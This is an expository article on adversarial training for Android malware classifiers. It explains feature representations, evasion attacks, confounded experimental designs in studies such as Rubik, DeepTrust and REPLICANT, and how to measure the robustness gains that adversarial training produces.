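# Controlled Experiments on Adversarial Training for Security Classifiers: Separating the Effects of Data Volume, Distribution, Splits and Training Settings

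## Adversarial training and why its results are hard to compare

Adversarial training hardens a machine-learning classifier against adversarial examples (AEs), which are inputs altered to fool it. An attack algorithm alters training inputs so that the current model mislabels them, the model learns to label the altered inputs correctly, and the cycle repeats until training ends. Much of the research on the method concerns images, but it matters at least as much for malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and other security classifiers, because attackers gain from every mistake. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) built a framework called Rubik to study the method. They chose to test it on Android malware because public archives supply very large numbers of timestamped apps.

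Published results for security classifiers conflict. For example, studies disagree about whether realistic adversarial examples are better for training than unrealistic ones. Such conflicts are hard to settle. Suppose two papers, A and B, apply the same adversarial training algorithm to the same kind of neural network, then attack the hardened model with the same tool. In paper A, the model still detects 60% of the attacked malware, but in paper B it detects only 35%. Team A had 150,000 apps, divided them at random into training and test sets, and let the attack used in training change up to 50 features per app. Team B had 320,000 apps from another source, tested only on apps newer than the training ones, and set the limit at 20 features. Readers can't tell from the two papers what caused the gap of 25 percentage points. The extra data may have raised team B's detection rate while the harder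 test lowered it, or the lower feature limit may account for the whole gap.

Real papers differ in much the same way. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* that earlier studies had used datasets of different sizes, with different ratios of benign to malicious apps and of training to test data. They also reported different metrics and extracted features with different tools. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt 12 detectors and ran them under identical settings, many of the recent ones performed about equally well. Their comparison covers malware detectors in general, so it provides little direct evidence about adversarial training, but it suggests that part of the progress in earlier papers came from the setup. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) had already observed in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for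 Malware Classification* that most publications on attacks and defences used different datasets and model architectures.

### How an app becomes a vector

A malware classifier usually takes a feature vector as input, a list of numbers that a separate program computes from the app. The best-known method for Android apps comes from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). Its program scans the app's manifest, a file that declares what the app needs, and its disassembled code, without running the app. From the manifest it collects the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system events it listens for. From the code it collects calls to restricted system functions, the permissions those calls actually use, other calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

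Every distinct string in these eight sets gets one position in the vector. An app has a 1 there if it contains the string and a 0 if it does not. Malware that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, for instance, has a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and a 1 for telephony hardware. Vectors of this yes/no kind are almost universal in the field, according to *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024). The original detector did something very simple with them. It gave each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, added up the weights of the features present in app $x$, and flagged the app if the total exceeded a threshold $t$:

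$$\sum_{s \in x} w_s > t$$

Later studies mostly reuse the representation, still called DREBIN, with other classifiers. Its features come from the apps in each dataset, so their number varies. Arp and colleagues had roughly 545,000, while *DeepTrust* (2025) reports 1,461,078 in the training data of a more recent benchmark. Any one app contains only a tiny fraction of these features, so its vector is sparse (nearly all zeros). Researchers therefore usually keep only the 10,000 most informative features, which *DRMD* (2025) describes as standard, but Podschwadt and Takabi kept 500. Two papers that both report using DREBIN may thus give their models quite different inputs.

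RAMDA, the other representation, has only 379 features, which cover permissions, intent actions (the kinds of message that Android components exchange) and sensitive system calls. It is denser than DREBIN, meaning that ones make up a larger share of the vector. Bostani and colleagues use both representations because of this contrast. The contrast also affects how to interpret a limit on the number of features an attack can change, since fifty features are 0.5% of a 10,000-feature DREBIN vector but 13% of a RAMDA vector.

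### Evasion, and which evasions are real

An evasion attack alters malware so that a detector labels it benign. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes attacks in the problem space from attacks in the feature space. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the real objects, here apps, and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains their vectors. A feature mapping $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$ turns an app $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack changes the numbers in $x$ directly, while a problem-space attack changes the app $z$, which changes $x$ through $\varphi$.

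For software, $\varphi$ has no inverse, so an attack may find a vector that fools the detector but that no working app produces. The mapping is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply follow the model's gradient back to the code. Code that switches on one feature also tends to switch on others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT* that changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding something to the app, whereas changing it from 1 to 0 may remove a function that the malware needs.

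An adversarial example is realizable if it corresponds to a program that could exist and do harm. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code before classification. Keeping the malware working is therefore not enough. One early attack did so by adding entries only to the manifest, but a defender could detect and discard permissions that the app never uses.

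Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and feature space, while a zero-knowledge attacker can only submit apps and observe the outputs. Four attacks recur in the experiments on Android malware, and their access and realism matter most for judging a defence.

| Attack | Access to the model | Where it makes changes | Realizable AEs? |
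|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Full, including gradients | Feature space | Not guaranteed |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | Full, including gradients | Feature space | Not guaranteed |
| PK-Greedy | Perfect knowledge | Problem space | Yes |
| EvadeDroid | Zero knowledge | Problem space | Yes |

Bostani and colleagues call the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues PK-Greedy. *EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) introduces the attack of the same name.

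### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and malware studies have adopted it with small changes. For yes/no features it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_0 \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

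The classifier $f_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The vector $x'$ is an altered version of $x$, and $y$ is the true label, which the alteration does not change. The expression $\|x'-x\|_0$ counts the features that differ between the two vectors, and the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ caps that count. Image studies often limit the largest change to any single pixel instead. As Podschwadt and Takabi point out, that measure is useless for yes/no features because it equals 1 whenever any feature changes.

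Computing the inner maximum means finding the worst altered version within the bound. Researchers cannot try every possibility, because there are about $3 \times 10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 features out of 10,000. They approximate the maximum with an attack such as PGD, so the result of training depends on the attack and the bound they choose. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD on images. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that much worse alterations are hard to find by following gradients. This finding may not carry over to yes/no features in software, which, unlike pixels, do not vary continuously.

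The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ outside the brackets averages the worst-case loss over $D$, the distribution of apps and their labels. Researchers can only estimate this average from a training set drawn from part of $D$, so the estimate depends on the number of apps, their source and age, the reliability of their labels and the share used for training. For the outer minimum, training searches for the parameters that minimize the average, and how low the average gets depends on the type of classifier and the training procedure. So in the imagined papers, the different datasets and splits change the average, and the limits of 50 and 20 features change the maximum.

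In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training samples, the attack generates adversarial examples against the current model, and the training step adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on them. The attack on the next batch then targets the adjusted model. If training makes the true worst-case loss very small, no alteration within the bound can fool the model on data from $D$. This guarantee does not extend to larger alterations or to apps unlike those in $D$.

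Adversarial retraining is simpler. A researcher generates a batch of adversarial examples, adds them to the training set with the correct labels, and trains again. The examples target the old model, so the retrained one may have weaknesses they don't cover. Podschwadt and Takabi recount an earlier experiment in which adding more than 100 adversarial examples left the network more vulnerable than before. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) separates the two methods, comparing a standard classifier, the same classifier after retraining on ready-made adversarial samples, and a classifier whose training models the interaction between attacker and defender. It evaluates all three on the same fixed test set. Many papers call retraining "adversarial training", so two abstracts that use the term may describe different methods.

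### Clean performance and robust accuracy

Clean performance is how well a detector does on apps that nobody has altered. Studies usually report it as the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall $R$ (the share of malware that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 10% of apps are malware, a detector that labels every app benign is 90% accurate but catches no malware, so its recall is zero and its F1 score is zero by convention.

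Robust accuracy is the percentage of attacked malware samples that the classifier still detects. Many papers instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage that evades detection, which equals 100 minus the robust accuracy on the same samples. A good F1 score does not indicate either number. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that F1 scores stayed stable while the detection of adversarial samples collapsed in experiments on data poisoning, where misleading samples are planted in a training set.

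Robust accuracy is hard to compare between models because researchers normally attack only the malware that a model already detects. Bostani and colleagues, for example, start from 1,000 such samples. This keeps ordinary misses out of the count, but different models detect different malware. Suppose one model detects 950 of 1,000 unaltered samples, another detects 600, and the attack fools each model on 40% of the samples it detected. Both models have a robust accuracy of 60%, but the first still catches 570 pieces of malware and the second only 360. The weaker model may also have been attacked only on the samples that are easiest to detect. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) addresses this by attacking only the malware that every model in the comparison detects.

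### What sets security data apart from images

Even with the right measures, practices borrowed from image research can mislead a malware study. Unlike a slightly altered image, a slightly altered feature vector may not correspond to any valid program. Malware samples are also scarce, so a dataset's total size can overstate how much data is available for generating adversarial examples. Recent studies aim for about 10% malware to match real conditions, and since evasion concerns only malware, a dataset of 150,000 apps gives the training attack about 15,000 samples to start from.

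Software also changes over time (concept drift), partly because malware authors adapt to avoid detection. McFadden and colleagues warn that ignoring time order when splitting data into training and test sets can substantially inflate performance. This alone would give team A, with its random split, an easier test than team B. Labels are also uncertain. Dataset builders commonly rely on antivirus engines and choose how many must flag a file before it counts as malware, so the same app can have different labels in two datasets. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists inaccurate labels and samples that do not represent the real distribution among the field's common pitfalls. It adds that the ratio between classes can shift as attackers change their behaviour.

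### Confounding

Two factors are confounded when they change together, so the result cannot be attributed to either one. Podschwadt and Takabi aimed for a consistent comparison, but their datasets differed in size, class balance and features. They ran the same JSMA attack, with the same limit of 25 changed features, against undefended networks with the same hidden layers. The attack evaded detection 33% of the time on the first dataset, which had over 120,000 apps, about 5,500 of them malware, and 500 selected features. It evaded detection 100% of the time on the second, which had 398 apps, half of them malware, and 330 features that recorded only permissions. Feature selection may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but their experiment does not isolate its effect from those of size and class balance.

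A single before-and-after comparison can also be confounded. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, reports that retraining with adversarial samples cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. The original models chose between two labels, normal and attack, while the retrained models had a third, adversarial. The drop may be due entirely to the new samples or partly to the new label. Retraining a two-label model on the same samples would have helped separate the two effects.

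Comparing the attacks used to measure robustness raises the same difficulty. McFadden and colleagues observe that papers often introduce a new strategy for choosing changes together with a new set of permitted changes. Either could cause a higher success rate, so their comparison uses the same set of permitted changes for every attack.

The imagined papers A and B differ in their data, split and feature limit. Two options for each make eight possible combinations, and the papers cover two that share no option. To find out what the limit of 50 features contributed to team A's result, someone would have to retrain on team A's apps with team A's split and change only the limit, from 50 to 20.

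## How a controlled framework is built

Retraining on team A's apps with a limit of 20 features instead of 50 would be an experiment with one factor. A factor is a variable that researchers set on purpose, and its levels are the values they give it. Everything else stays fixed, so any difference in the results comes from the limit or from random variation between training runs. The result would apply to team A's data and neural network, but the same change might affect another classifier differently.

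To find out, researchers can vary both factors and test every combination, which is called a factorial experiment. The smallest version has two factors with two levels each. In the table below, the factors are adversarial training and the type of classifier. The figures are invented and show the percentage of attacked malware that each model still detects.

| Invented example | Vanilla model | Hardened model | Effect of adversarial training |
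|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Linear classifier | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Average | 25% | 35% | +10 points |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factors. An interaction is the extent to which its effect differs between those levels:

$$\text{main effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-20)+(10-30)\big] = 10$$

$$\text{interaction} = (60-20)-(10-30) = 60$$

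The interaction would be zero if adversarial training had added the same number of points to both classifiers. Here it is six times the main effect, and the average gain of 10 points is misleading because neither classifier gained that amount. A company that relied on the average and adversarially trained its linear classifier would cut its detection rate from 30% to 10%. The average also depends on which classifiers the researchers include. Adding a second neural network with the same 40-point gain would raise it to 20 points.

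If one paper tested only a neural network and another only a linear classifier, they could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Some of the conflicts in the literature may have arisen this way. The example is exaggerated, but Bostani and colleagues did find that the effect of adversarial training on clean performance depended on the model. It often lowered clean performance for linear classifiers and decision trees but barely changed it for deep networks.

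Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations, and ten factors with two levels each make 1,024. Researchers therefore tend to vary a few factors and fix the rest. They then learn nothing about the effects of the fixed factors, or how changing them would have altered the other results.

### Rubik's dimensions and factors

Rubik applies this approach to adversarial training. Its four dimensions, which follow from the min-max objective, are the data, the feature representation, the classifier, and the robust optimisation settings, which control the search for adversarial examples. Together they contain ten training factors. In his dissertation *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, which includes the framework, Bostani (2025) describes such factors as intertwined, so he expects them to interact.

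The data dimension has two factors, volume and distribution. Distribution covers where the apps come from and when they were released. Both factors matter because attackers may create adversarial examples unlike anything in the training set, and adversarial training may offer little protection against them. Users can import datasets of different sizes and sources and choose what proportion of the apps goes into the training, validation and test sets.

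Feature representations differ in dimensionality (the length of the vector), sparsity and type, such as yes/no or continuous values. Bostani and colleagues expected these differences to affect a model's blind spots, the regions where it labels malware benign because it has seen too few training samples there. Shorter vectors should leave smaller blind spots, which adversarial training can cover more easily.

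The classifier dimension has one factor, flexibility. A linear classifier separates malware from benign apps with a flat boundary, so tilting it to catch one adversarial example tilts it everywhere, and the correction for the next example may undo the first. A flexible classifier can bend its boundary around each example. Bostani and colleagues therefore expected linear models to forget earlier adversarial examples as training went on.

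The other four factors are the robust optimisation settings, which apply only to hardened models:

- **AE confidence** is how strongly the model believes its wrong answer. Bostani and colleagues expected high-confidence examples to expose more blind spots.
- **The perturbation bound** controls how far from the original app the training attack can search.
- **The adversarial fraction** is the share of malware samples used to make adversarial examples. A larger share should help mainly if the original malware is varied.
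- **Domain constraints** determine whether the training attack must produce realizable examples. If it must, training concentrates on regions that real attackers can reach.

Rubik treats evaluation separately because changing the test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. The evaluation factors for clean performance are reliability and completeness, which correspond to the precision and recall in the F1 score. The factors for robustness are how many adversarial examples the model detects, how realistic the attack is, and how much the attacker knows. Bostani and colleagues therefore tested models against two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which assume different levels of access.

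Two more tools help explain the scores. One counts how often the training attack and the test attack each change a given feature, then plots the two counts against each other. A large overlap suggests that training covered the features attackers use. The other estimates how rough the decision boundary is by drawing random vectors within the perturbation bound around a training sample and checking how often the model's prediction changes. Roughness was a poor guide to robustness, and overlap was more informative.

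### The Android experiments

Bostani and colleagues filled in the framework as follows. The DREBIN20 dataset and the DREBIN representation are different things despite their names.

| Component | What the experiments used |
|---|---|
| DREBIN20 dataset | 151,473 apps from 2016–2018, including 15,765 malware samples; label threshold of 4 |
| APIGraph dataset | 322,594 apps from 2012–2018, including 32,089 malware samples; label threshold of 15 |
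| Feature representations | DREBIN, cut to 10,000 features; RAMDA, with 379 |
| Classifiers | Deep neural network, linear support vector machine (SVM), decision tree |
| Attacks in training | PGD, JSMA, PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid |
| Attacks in testing | PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid |

Both datasets are about 10% malware, and their apps are spread evenly over the years. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. An app counts as benign only if no engine flags it. Both datasets leave out apps with some flags, but too few to count as malware, which means 1 to 14 flags in APIGraph and 1 to 3 in DREBIN20. The two datasets may therefore differ in how many borderline cases they contain.

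Bostani and colleagues built all three classifiers in PyTorch, a neural network library, to control the training process. They approximated the linear SVM with a single-layer neural network and checked it against a standard implementation. The decision tree is a "soft" one, which sends each app down both sides of every branch with learned probabilities. An ordinary tree makes abrupt yes/no decisions, so it has no useful gradients for PGD to follow. The results for the soft tree, which has a depth of only five, may not apply to ordinary decision trees or to the random forests that many detectors use.

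Bostani and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of two datasets, two representations and three classifiers. In the main experiment on the perturbation bound, they hardened each combination with PGD and with JSMA at 20 bounds, from 5 to 100 features in steps of 5, and held the adversarial fraction at 50%. In the experiment on the fraction, they held the bound at 50 features and compared fractions of 20%, 60% and 100%.

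They studied domain constraints by training with PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid as well as PGD and JSMA. Working with real apps makes training much slower, so they used only DREBIN20 for this part. For each combination, they picked the bound at which the realistic attack succeeded most often. With PK-Greedy and RAMDA features, for example, the bound was 90 for the neural network, 75 for the tree and 25 for the SVM.

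### What the experiments can separate

Whether an experiment isolates the effect of a factor depends on what else changed along with it, so a framework with ten adjustable factors does not guarantee that each factor's effect can be measured separately.

| Factor | Levels tested | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | About 151,000 or 323,000 apps | Together with source, period and label threshold |
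| Data distribution | DREBIN20 or APIGraph | Together with volume |
| Dimensionality | 10,000 or 379 features | Together with sparsity and the content of the features |
| Sparsity | Sparse or denser | Together with dimensionality and content |
| Type of representation | Yes/no features only | Adjustable, but fixed |
| Classifier flexibility | Three classifiers | Alone in the bound and fraction experiments, apart from each classifier's own settings |
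| AE confidence | PGD or JSMA | Through the choice of attack |
| Perturbation bound | 5 to 100 features | Together with the limit on the test attack |
| Adversarial fraction | 20%, 60% or 100% | Alone |
| Domain constraints | Realistic or unrealistic training attack | Through the choice of attack |

The split proportions, which users can also adjust, never varied.

The experiment on the adversarial fraction is the best controlled, because the data, classifier, attack and bound stayed the same within each combination while the fraction changed. The comparison of training attacks is also well controlled, because PGD, JSMA and the realistic attack shared the same bound in each comparison. But PGD and JSMA differ in how they search as well as in the confidence of the examples they produce, so confidence is one of several possible reasons for any difference in robustness between models hardened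 with them. The evidence that PGD's examples have higher confidence comes from ten randomly chosen malware samples and one vanilla network.

Realistic attacks raise the same problem, because PK-Greedy differs from PGD both in that it satisfies domain constraints and in how its changes are selected. To isolate the effect of the constraints, researchers could run the same attack with and without them. Comparisons between classifiers in this part of the study are weaker still, because the bound changed too. If the network hardened with PK-Greedy resists attack better than the SVM, the reason may be its flexibility or its bound of 90 features instead of 25.

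Bostani and colleagues changed the perturbation bound in training and testing together, so a model trained with a bound of 10 features was tested against attacks limited to 10 features. They did this deliberately, because training within a bound is expected to give resistance only within that bound. They also adjusted the scores because a tight limit on attacks helps even a vanilla model. Still, the results for bounds from 5 to 100 features reflect changes in both training and testing. A smaller experiment with PGD separated the two by raising the training bound from 100 to 800 and testing each model against attacks with a range of limits.

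The two representations also differ in length, density and content. Bostani and colleagues conclude that short, dense representations are easier to harden than long, sparse ones. That is true of these two, but the comparison doesn't show whether length or density matters more. Training on DREBIN's 379 most informative features would help separate the effects, since it would shorten the vector while keeping the same kind of content, though it would probably change the density too.

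### Volume and distribution

For questions about data, the most important gap is between DREBIN20 and APIGraph. APIGraph has more than twice as many apps, covers four more years and uses a much higher label threshold. If a hardened model does better on one dataset, any of these differences could be the cause, or the effects of two could partly cancel out. The experiments provide only two data points, and all the data factors change between them.

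Rubik's software would allow a better comparison. Researchers could draw 150,000 apps at random from the APIGraph training data, train one model on this sample and another on the full set, and test both on the same apps. The source, period and label threshold would match, so any difference in results would reflect data volume. To compare distributions, they could train on samples of equal size from the two datasets. These samples would still differ in both period and label threshold. To separate those effects, researchers could relabel the same apps with thresholds of 4 and 15, or restrict APIGraph to 2016–2018.

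Researchers can change data volume by accident while studying something else. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, discuss an earlier study that linked near-duplicate apps to inflated detection scores. Removing duplicates also shrinks the dataset, and can shrink it a lot if "duplicate" is defined loosely. They point out that this loss of data might produce similar results on its own. A control group that lost the same number of randomly chosen apps would show how much of the drop in detection scores came from size.

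None of Rubik's ten main findings is about the size or source of a dataset, so it would be unfair to call it a failed experiment on data volume. One finding is that the amount and distribution of adversarial examples matter, but this refers to the adversarial fraction, which changes how many examples the training attack makes from the same apps. The second dataset serves mainly as a replication. A pattern that appears in both DREBIN20 and APIGraph is unlikely to be a quirk of one collection. Confounding between the datasets does little to weaken that argument, but it matters when explaining why their results differ. The paper's abstract goes further, however, and lists factors within the data among those whose influence the experiments confirm.

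Bostani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested three classifiers to represent broader groups, because the number of combinations grows too fast to cover every algorithm. They used only yes/no features and suggest that graph-based or continuous representations could behave quite differently, partly because a new representation changes what attackers can do. They also want tests with more kinds of attack, including attacks developed against one model and used on another. They argue that adversarial training does not depend on the platform, since it works on feature vectors, but all their evidence comes from Android.

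### Fixing the data and varying the methods

Rubik keeps the basic method and varies the conditions. A shared benchmark instead gives everyone the same training data and tests, so that only the methods differ. This differs from the usual practice described by Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in which researchers collect their own apps, make their own split and typically report F1 scores of around 95%.

Researchers can create common conditions by rebuilding old detectors. Molina-Coronado and colleagues set out to compare ten influential Android detectors from 2014–2019 in one framework. All ten had used custom collections of apps, and only two had published code. The team had to reimplement most of the others, often without knowing important parameter values, and gave up on one because its paper left out too much. When a rebuilt detector does badly, readers can't be sure whether the original method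 or the reconstruction is at fault.

A competition avoids this problem because the entrants run their own methods. ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI, organised one on Android malware for a machine-learning security conference in April 2025. The event announcement, ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, told participants to train on the challenge dataset and evaluate their models with the organisers' code. *DeepTrust*, which presents the winning entry for feature-space attacks, describes the rules in detail.

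The training set contained about 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. All the test apps were newer. The competition had three tracks:

| Track | Test | Apps | Winning measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | Up to 25, 50 or 100 changed features | 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious, 2020–2022 | Malware detected after up to 100 changes |
| Problem-space attack | Modified apps, with up to 100 changed features | Same as above | Malware detected after the attack |
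| Concept drift | Newer apps, with no attack | Four sets of 25,000, from 2020 to 2022 | F1 score summarised over time |

Entrants in the feature-space track could use only DREBIN features, and the attacker knew those features and saw the model's confidence scores. In the problem-space track, entrants could extract any features, and the attacker knew neither the model nor its features. The detection rates here cover all 1,250 malicious apps, so both ordinary misses and successful attacks lower them. Robust accuracy in Rubik, by contrast, is measured only on malware the model already detects.

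Both attack tracks also required a detector to flag no more than 1% of benign apps. Without this limit, entrants could score well by flagging almost everything. One of the networks inside DeepTrust, used on its own, detected 47.0% of the malware when up to 25 of the malware's features were changed, compared with 43.3% for the complete system. But it flagged 1.7% of benign apps, so it would not have qualified.

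With up to 100 changes, DeepTrust detected 19.9% of the malware, the next-best entry 5.4%, and the original Drebin method none. Because the entries were compared under common conditions, different training apps or easier tests cannot explain these gaps. But the ranking does not show which part of DeepTrust caused its lead. The system passes apps through a sequence of adversarially trained networks until one makes the decision. It also uses softened training labels and a separate anomaly detector, and its developers tuned the settings at each stage. One of its networks, with weaker adversarial training and no softened labels, detected only 4.3% by itself, slightly less than the runner-up.

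The ranking also cannot show how the training data affects the results, because every method uses the same training set. A method that wins with 75,000 apps might lose with 300,000. To test this, the organisers would have to offer training sets of several sizes, which would turn the benchmark into a factorial experiment.

Researchers can also run controlled experiments inside a benchmark. *DeepTrust* includes an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Its standard and adversarially trained networks had the same architecture, starting weights and training data. The amount of training was also comparable, because the adversarial algorithm reuses each batch of apps several times but makes proportionally fewer passes through the whole dataset.

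When up to 25 features of the malware were changed, the vanilla network detected 15.3% of it. A network trained against attacks that changed up to 75 features detected 31.4%, and one trained with a limit of 100 detected 37.7%. This is much better evidence for adversarial training than the competition ranking. But the 1% limit on false alarms was dropped in the ablation, and the share of benign apps flagged rose from 0.4% in the vanilla network to 1.1% and 1.6% in the adversarially trained ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more apps of any kind. Adjusting the decision thresholds until all three networks flagged the same share of benign apps would rule out that explanation.

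## Measuring the gain that adversarial training caused

Robust accuracy after adversarial training includes the robustness the classifier would have had without it. To measure the gain, researchers have to train a vanilla version of the same classifier on the same data and attack it in the same way. If the adversarially trained detector catches 60% of attacked malware and the vanilla version catches 55%, the training added 5 percentage points.

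Bostani and colleagues build this comparison into their scores. They write $R_v$ for the robust accuracy of the vanilla model and $R_h$ for that of the hardened model, both under the same attack with the same limit on changed features. The gain from adversarial training is the difference:

$$R_{AT} = R_h - R_v$$

The same gain can mean very different things. Ten extra points are a large improvement for a model that started at 85%, because they remove two thirds of the evasions that were left. For a model that started at 5%, they remove about a tenth. Bostani and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which gives the relative gain:

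$$R_{rel} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

This formula has a simple meaning. Let $S_v$ and $S_h$ be the attack success rates against the two models, so that $R_v = 100 - S_v$ and $R_h = 100 - S_h$. Substituting these gives:

$$R_{rel} = \frac{(100 - S_h) - (100 - S_v)}{S_v} \times 100 = \frac{S_v - S_h}{S_v} \times 100$$

The relative gain is the percentage by which adversarial training cut the attack success rate. Epidemiologists calculate vaccine efficacy in the same way, from the rates of disease in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

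| Invented example | Vanilla | Hardened | Gain | Attack success rate | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 80% → 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 30% → 15% | 50% |

A company choosing between the two hardened models should pick B, which detects more of the attacked malware. Adversarial training helped A more in absolute terms, adding 40 detections per 100 attacks compared with 15 for B. In relative terms it helped both equally, because it halved the attacker's success rate on each. A paper that reported only the hardened models' scores would make the training look more effective on B.

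Bostani and colleagues recommend the relative gain for comparing models that start from different baselines, such as neural networks with DREBIN and RAMDA features. This measure treats a cut in attack success rate from 80% to 40% as equivalent to one from 30% to 15%. That equivalence is a convention, and the attacks that still succeed against a fairly robust model may be the hardest to stop.

### Where the relative gain misleads

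The ratio becomes unstable when the vanilla model's robust accuracy is already close to 100%. If adversarial training lowers it from 97% to 94%, the relative gain is −100%, because accuracy fell by three points and could have risen by only three. That is correct in the sense that attack success doubled, from 3% to 6%. But a fall from 20% to 17%, which loses just as many detections, gives a relative gain of only −3.75%.

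The relative gain can never exceed 100%, but it has almost no lower limit. A fall from 99% to 90% gives −900%, and one such result could dominate an average over many models. Chance also affects the relative gain more when $R_v$ is close to 100%. If 10 of 1,000 attacked samples evade the vanilla model, then three evasions more or fewer against the hardened model shift the relative gain by 30 percentage points. Such high values of $R_v$ are most likely when attacks can change very few features. Papers can avoid the problem by reporting $R_v$ and $R_h$, from which readers can calculate either kind of gain.

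Both measures also ignore benign apps, so a classifier that flagged everything could score a relative gain of 100%. Real hardened models can also flag more benign apps. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested a vanilla neural network and several defended versions on 23,196 Android apps, about half of them malicious. The vanilla network wrongly flagged 3.1% of benign apps, while two adversarially trained networks flagged 6.5% and 9.6%. If those rates held in a collection with 10% malware, the last network would raise about 86 false alarms per 1,000 apps instead of 28. It would catch 99 of the 100 unaltered malware samples instead of 98, in addition to any gain under attack.

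### What the test attack must hold fixed

The gain depends on the attack as well as the models. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran seven feature-space attacks against the same networks, with no limit on how many features they could change. The table gives the success rates of four of them. AT-rFGSM was trained on a single type of gradient attack, and AT-MaxMA on a mixture of attacks.

| Test attack | Vanilla network | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA |
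|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 (a version of PGD) | 100% | 80.0% | 32.8% |
| CW | 100% | 68.4% | 65.4% |
| σ-zero | 100% | 86.0% | 92.6% |
| σ-binary | 100% | 99.5% | 96.6% |

All four attacks defeated the vanilla network every time, so $R_v$ is zero and the gain equals the relative gain. AT-MaxMA's gain is 67% under PGD-ℓ1 but 3% under σ-binary. The ranking of the two defences also depends on the attack. AT-MaxMA looks far better under PGD-ℓ1, but AT-rFGSM does better under σ-zero.

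The limit on changed features has a similar effect. When σ-binary was the test attack and could change at most 10 features, AT-MaxMA cut attack success from 94.8% to 23.3%, a relative gain of 75%. For the same pair of networks, the relative gain was 35% with a limit of 50 and 3% with no limit, so a paper could truthfully report any of these three gains.

Weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. In an earlier evaluation of a defence called PAD-SMA, none of 15 gradient-based attacks succeeded more than 17% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for yes/no features, called σ-binary, which succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.6% of the time when given up to 10,000 optimisation steps per sample.

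A fair comparison of two models uses the same malware samples, attack algorithm, computing effort, permitted modifications, limit on changes and level of access to each model, including the number of queries. A comparison of two attacks keeps all of these the same except the algorithm.

### Equal terms for every attack

McFadden and colleagues designed their study to meet these conditions. They introduce REPLICANT, an attack that uses reinforcement learning. It learns from rewards which modifications to make to an app and when to submit the modified app to the detector. They compare REPLICANT with earlier attacks and then use it to harden detectors.

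Their dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021–2024. About 10% are malware, with a label threshold of two antivirus engines. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and mainly attacked malware from later years. The seven detectors are:

- a linear SVM
- SecSVM, a linear model that caps the weight of each feature
- a random forest
- DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network
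- RAMDA, a network that first compresses the feature vector
- HCC, which learns to place similar apps close together
- DRMD, which learns to detect malware by reinforcement learning

McFadden and colleagues combined each detector with three feature spaces: DREBIN and RAMDA, which are the same sizes as in Rubik, and APIGraph, which has 11,912 features. In this study, APIGraph is a representation that groups similar system functions, not the dataset of that name in Rubik. The adversarial training experiments use only DREBIN features.

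The attacker can modify malware only by adding pieces of code that earlier researchers took from benign apps and that don't break the malware. With DREBIN features, the attacker has 3,143 pieces to choose from. In the comparison of attacks, the target detector returns only a label, benign or malicious, and the attacker gets 20 queries per app. The attacker must get any other information from a surrogate, a detector that the attacker trains on separate data.

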